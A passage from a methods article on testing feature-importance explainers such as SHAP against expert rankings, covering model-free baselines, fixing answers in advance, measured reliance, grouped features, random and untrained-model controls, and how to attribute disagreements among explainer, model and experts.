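A correct list can still be too coarse. One measure of coarseness is the number of feature pairs the list puts in order. The 117 features in the cardiology study form 6,786 pairs. The one-feature list for AV block orders only 116 of them, or less than 2%, and all 20 methods got a perfect score on it. The 14-feature list for left bundle branch block orders 1,442 pairs, or 21%.

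A list may also be so easy to match that rankings made without the model do well. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* cites Amara and colleagues, who found that simple baselines such as PageRank, which scores nodes by how well connected they are, almost always beat purpose-built explainers on the older graph benchmarks. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) adds that even randomly chosen nodes or edges can recover some of the reference answers. Similarly, the chi-squared test in the cardiology study got a perfect score against an expert list without using the model.

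Before running any explainers, researchers should score a few rankings that ignore the model, such as one based on each feature's correlation with the outcome. If one of these scores close to the maximum, a high score for an explainer shows little about the model. Asking the experts for more detail can help, but only if they agree on it.

### A ranking fixed in advance

Experts who have seen an explanation may adopt it without noticing. Wilming and colleagues describe a pathologist who looks at a highlighted tissue image, picks out the familiar patterns and ignores the rest. Haufe and colleagues also worry about the opposite case, in which people change their beliefs to fit an incorrect explanation. A suppressor could cause this, because an explainer may highlight it in every model trained on the same data. An expert who has read several such studies could come to believe that the feature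 predicts the disease, and then include it in a ranking.

Even if the experts see none of the results, the researchers can also bias the comparison by choosing its criteria after seeing the rankings. The cardiology team would have had good medical reasons to switch to the American criteria, which mention the T wave, but if they had switched after looking at their rankings, the comparison would no longer have been a test. Choosing the agreement score, or the correlation at which a similar feature counts as a match, after seeing the rankings causes the same problem.

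The simplest safeguard is to save a dated copy of the experts' answers and the scoring rule before anyone computes an explanation. Researchers should also ask the experts whether they have seen feature importance charts for the same dataset, which is likely if the data is public and popular.

### A test design

A fair test starts by measuring what the model relies on. Researchers replace the values of each feature with values from other patients, one feature or group at a time, and record how much the output changes. They rank the features by the size of that change and compare the result with the experts' ranking. If the two rankings are far apart, the expert ranking is the wrong standard for judging explanations of this model, and it makes sense to end the test there. If they are close, the triangle inequality ensures that each explainer's distance from the expert ranking is close to its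 distance from the measured one, which limits how much a comparison between explainers can mislead.

*The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) points out that researchers can blame a mismatch on the explainer rather than the model when the answer key comes from the model itself.

Once a model's reliance on each feature has been measured, experts are often unnecessary for testing the explainer. But measured reliance has two weaknesses in common with deletion tests. It can involve unrealistic inputs, and features that can stand in for each other can hide each other's importance. An expert ranking has neither weakness, so an explainer that agrees with both the experts and the measurement has passed two tests that are unlikely to fail in the same way.

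The second step is to put strongly correlated features into groups and ask the experts to rank the groups. For SHAP, the values within a group should be summed for each patient before taking absolute values and averaging across patients. The clinic's two glucose columns then have a combined score of 0.42, and glucose ranks first again.

Grouping also solves the suppressor problem in the table above, where x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.71. Their SHAP values add up to 1 for each ill patient and −1 for each healthy one, so the group has an importance of 1. An expert would recognise this group as "blood pressure, given the patient's age" and rank it first. However, the test no longer covers the order of features within a group.

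Third, the researchers should test each explainer on several models, including at least one with a known fault. Zhao et al. (2023), in *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment*, trained a deliberately biased network and checked whether explainers revealed the bias. With tabular data, researchers could add a column that reveals the correct answer and confirm that the model uses it. A faithful explainer should agree less with the experts on this model. If its agreement with them stays the same, it is probably not describing the model.

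The test also needs controls. *GInX-Eval* (2023) runs the real explainers alongside three artificial ones, which return random scores, the reference answer and the reference answer inverted. These show what a useless, a perfect and a completely wrong explainer would score. Random rankings vary a lot, so one isn't enough. Balfaqih and Arief used 20 for each model and training run in their deletion test, and SHAP beat all 20 in each of the 120 combinations of model and run.

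Another control is to run the explainer on an untrained model, such as a network with random weights. This network has learned nothing about the task, so any agreement with the experts must come from the data or from how the explainer works. Haufe and colleagues mention that explanations of images often look like the output of a simple edge detector. An explainer that highlights edges would outline the organs in a scan even if the network were untrained.

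This control would have been useful in the sanctions study, where SHAP with an all-zero baseline would have matched many of the experts' zeros even on an untrained network. A random forest has no untrained state, but researchers can train one on shuffled labels instead.

Finally, the report of the results should include the agreement between the experts, because it limits how well any explainer can do. If there are no ties, the limit follows from Kendall's W:

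highest possible average rank correlation with the experts = √W

For the three doctors who ranked four features for diabetes risk, W was 0.38, so the limit is 0.61. The ranking based on their rank sums (BMI, glucose, age, blood pressure) correlates with the individual doctors' rankings at 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, an average of 0.6. If a model followed this ranking exactly and an explainer reproduced the ranking perfectly, the explainer would still score only 0.6.

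The average correlation between pairs of experts is a lower and more practical target than the formula's upper limit. For the five CLOUT physicians, the average was 0.71 and the limit was about 0.88.

### Labels from the experts' own rule

A stronger version of the test keeps the real patient data but replaces the recorded diagnoses with labels generated from the experts' rule, so the experts are certain to be right about the labels. For AV block, only recordings with a PR interval above 200 milliseconds would count as cases, which would change 259 of the 1,592 labels. A model that predicted the new labels almost perfectly would very probably be using the PR interval, since no other feature in the data correlated strongly with it.

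A model can still take shortcuts when the rule is more complicated. If a rule requires both a wide QRS complex and a notch, the data must include enough patients who have only one of the two, or the model can use one and ignore the other. Even then, researchers have to measure how much the model relies on each feature to confirm that it learned the whole rule. A points system is better than a list of criteria, because the points for each feature give the correct order of the features as well as the correct set.

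This version mostly loses the difficult cases. The labels would change for the 259 recordings where the diagnosis and the measured interval disagreed, perhaps because the software measured the interval badly or because the doctors noticed something else. The new labels wouldn't train the model to detect whatever the doctors noticed. The test also can't show how an explainer handles patterns that the experts don't know about, and finding such patterns is one of the main reasons to use an explainer.

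Another compromise is to add artificial lesions to real brain scans, as in a benchmark that Haufe and colleagues describe, so that researchers know exactly where the evidence is. *B-XAIC Dataset* (2025), which introduces a chemistry benchmark, notes that synthetic datasets often lack real-world complexity, while real datasets with known correct explanations are difficult or impossible to create. An explainer that fails on the simplified task is unlikely to be safe on the real one, but passing is weaker evidence that it is safe.

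### How to read a disagreement

When an explanation looks wrong, the fault may lie with the explainer or with the model. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that nobody can tell which by looking at the explanation. Scores have the same limitation. *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* (2023) concludes from experiments that benchmarks based on human perception mainly measure the quality of the model and explainer together. The experts may also be wrong, so there are three suspects. The checks work best in this order:

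| Check | Result | Likely source of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the explainer with measured reliance | They differ | Explainer error, or two definitions of importance |
| If they match, test the disputed feature on data from elsewhere | It no longer predicts the outcome | Model error, probably a shortcut |
| | It still predicts the outcome | Expert error, or a gap in the list |
| | It never predicted the outcome alone, but the model needs it | A suppressor or an interaction, so possibly nobody's error |

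Researchers should check the explainer first, because the other checks depend on knowing what the model does. If the explainer's ranking differs from the model's measured reliance on each feature, they should test the explainer on a model they can read directly before concluding that it is faulty. If it is right about that model, the explainer and the measurement may define importance differently, as SHAP and permutation importance do. The explainer and the model can also both be faulty, and the explainer may hide a shortcut the model uses, so researchers should still check the model after fixing the explainer.

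Data from elsewhere should come from a place unlikely to have the suspected shortcut. For a network that relies on a timestamp in the corner of an X-ray, this could be any hospital that doesn't print one. If accuracy falls there, the radiologists were right to object to the model. If a surprising feature keeps predicting the outcome in several hospitals, the experts should probably reconsider their list.

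This last check would fail for asthma. Wherever hospitals send asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, asthma will continue to predict survival, and the table would wrongly list the disagreement as the doctors' error. Withholding the extra care from some patients would settle the question, but no hospital could ethically do that. People settled it instead by knowing how hospitals treated these patients. A ranking can't record that kind of information, so researchers should also ask experts to write down why they expect each feature to matter and in which direction.
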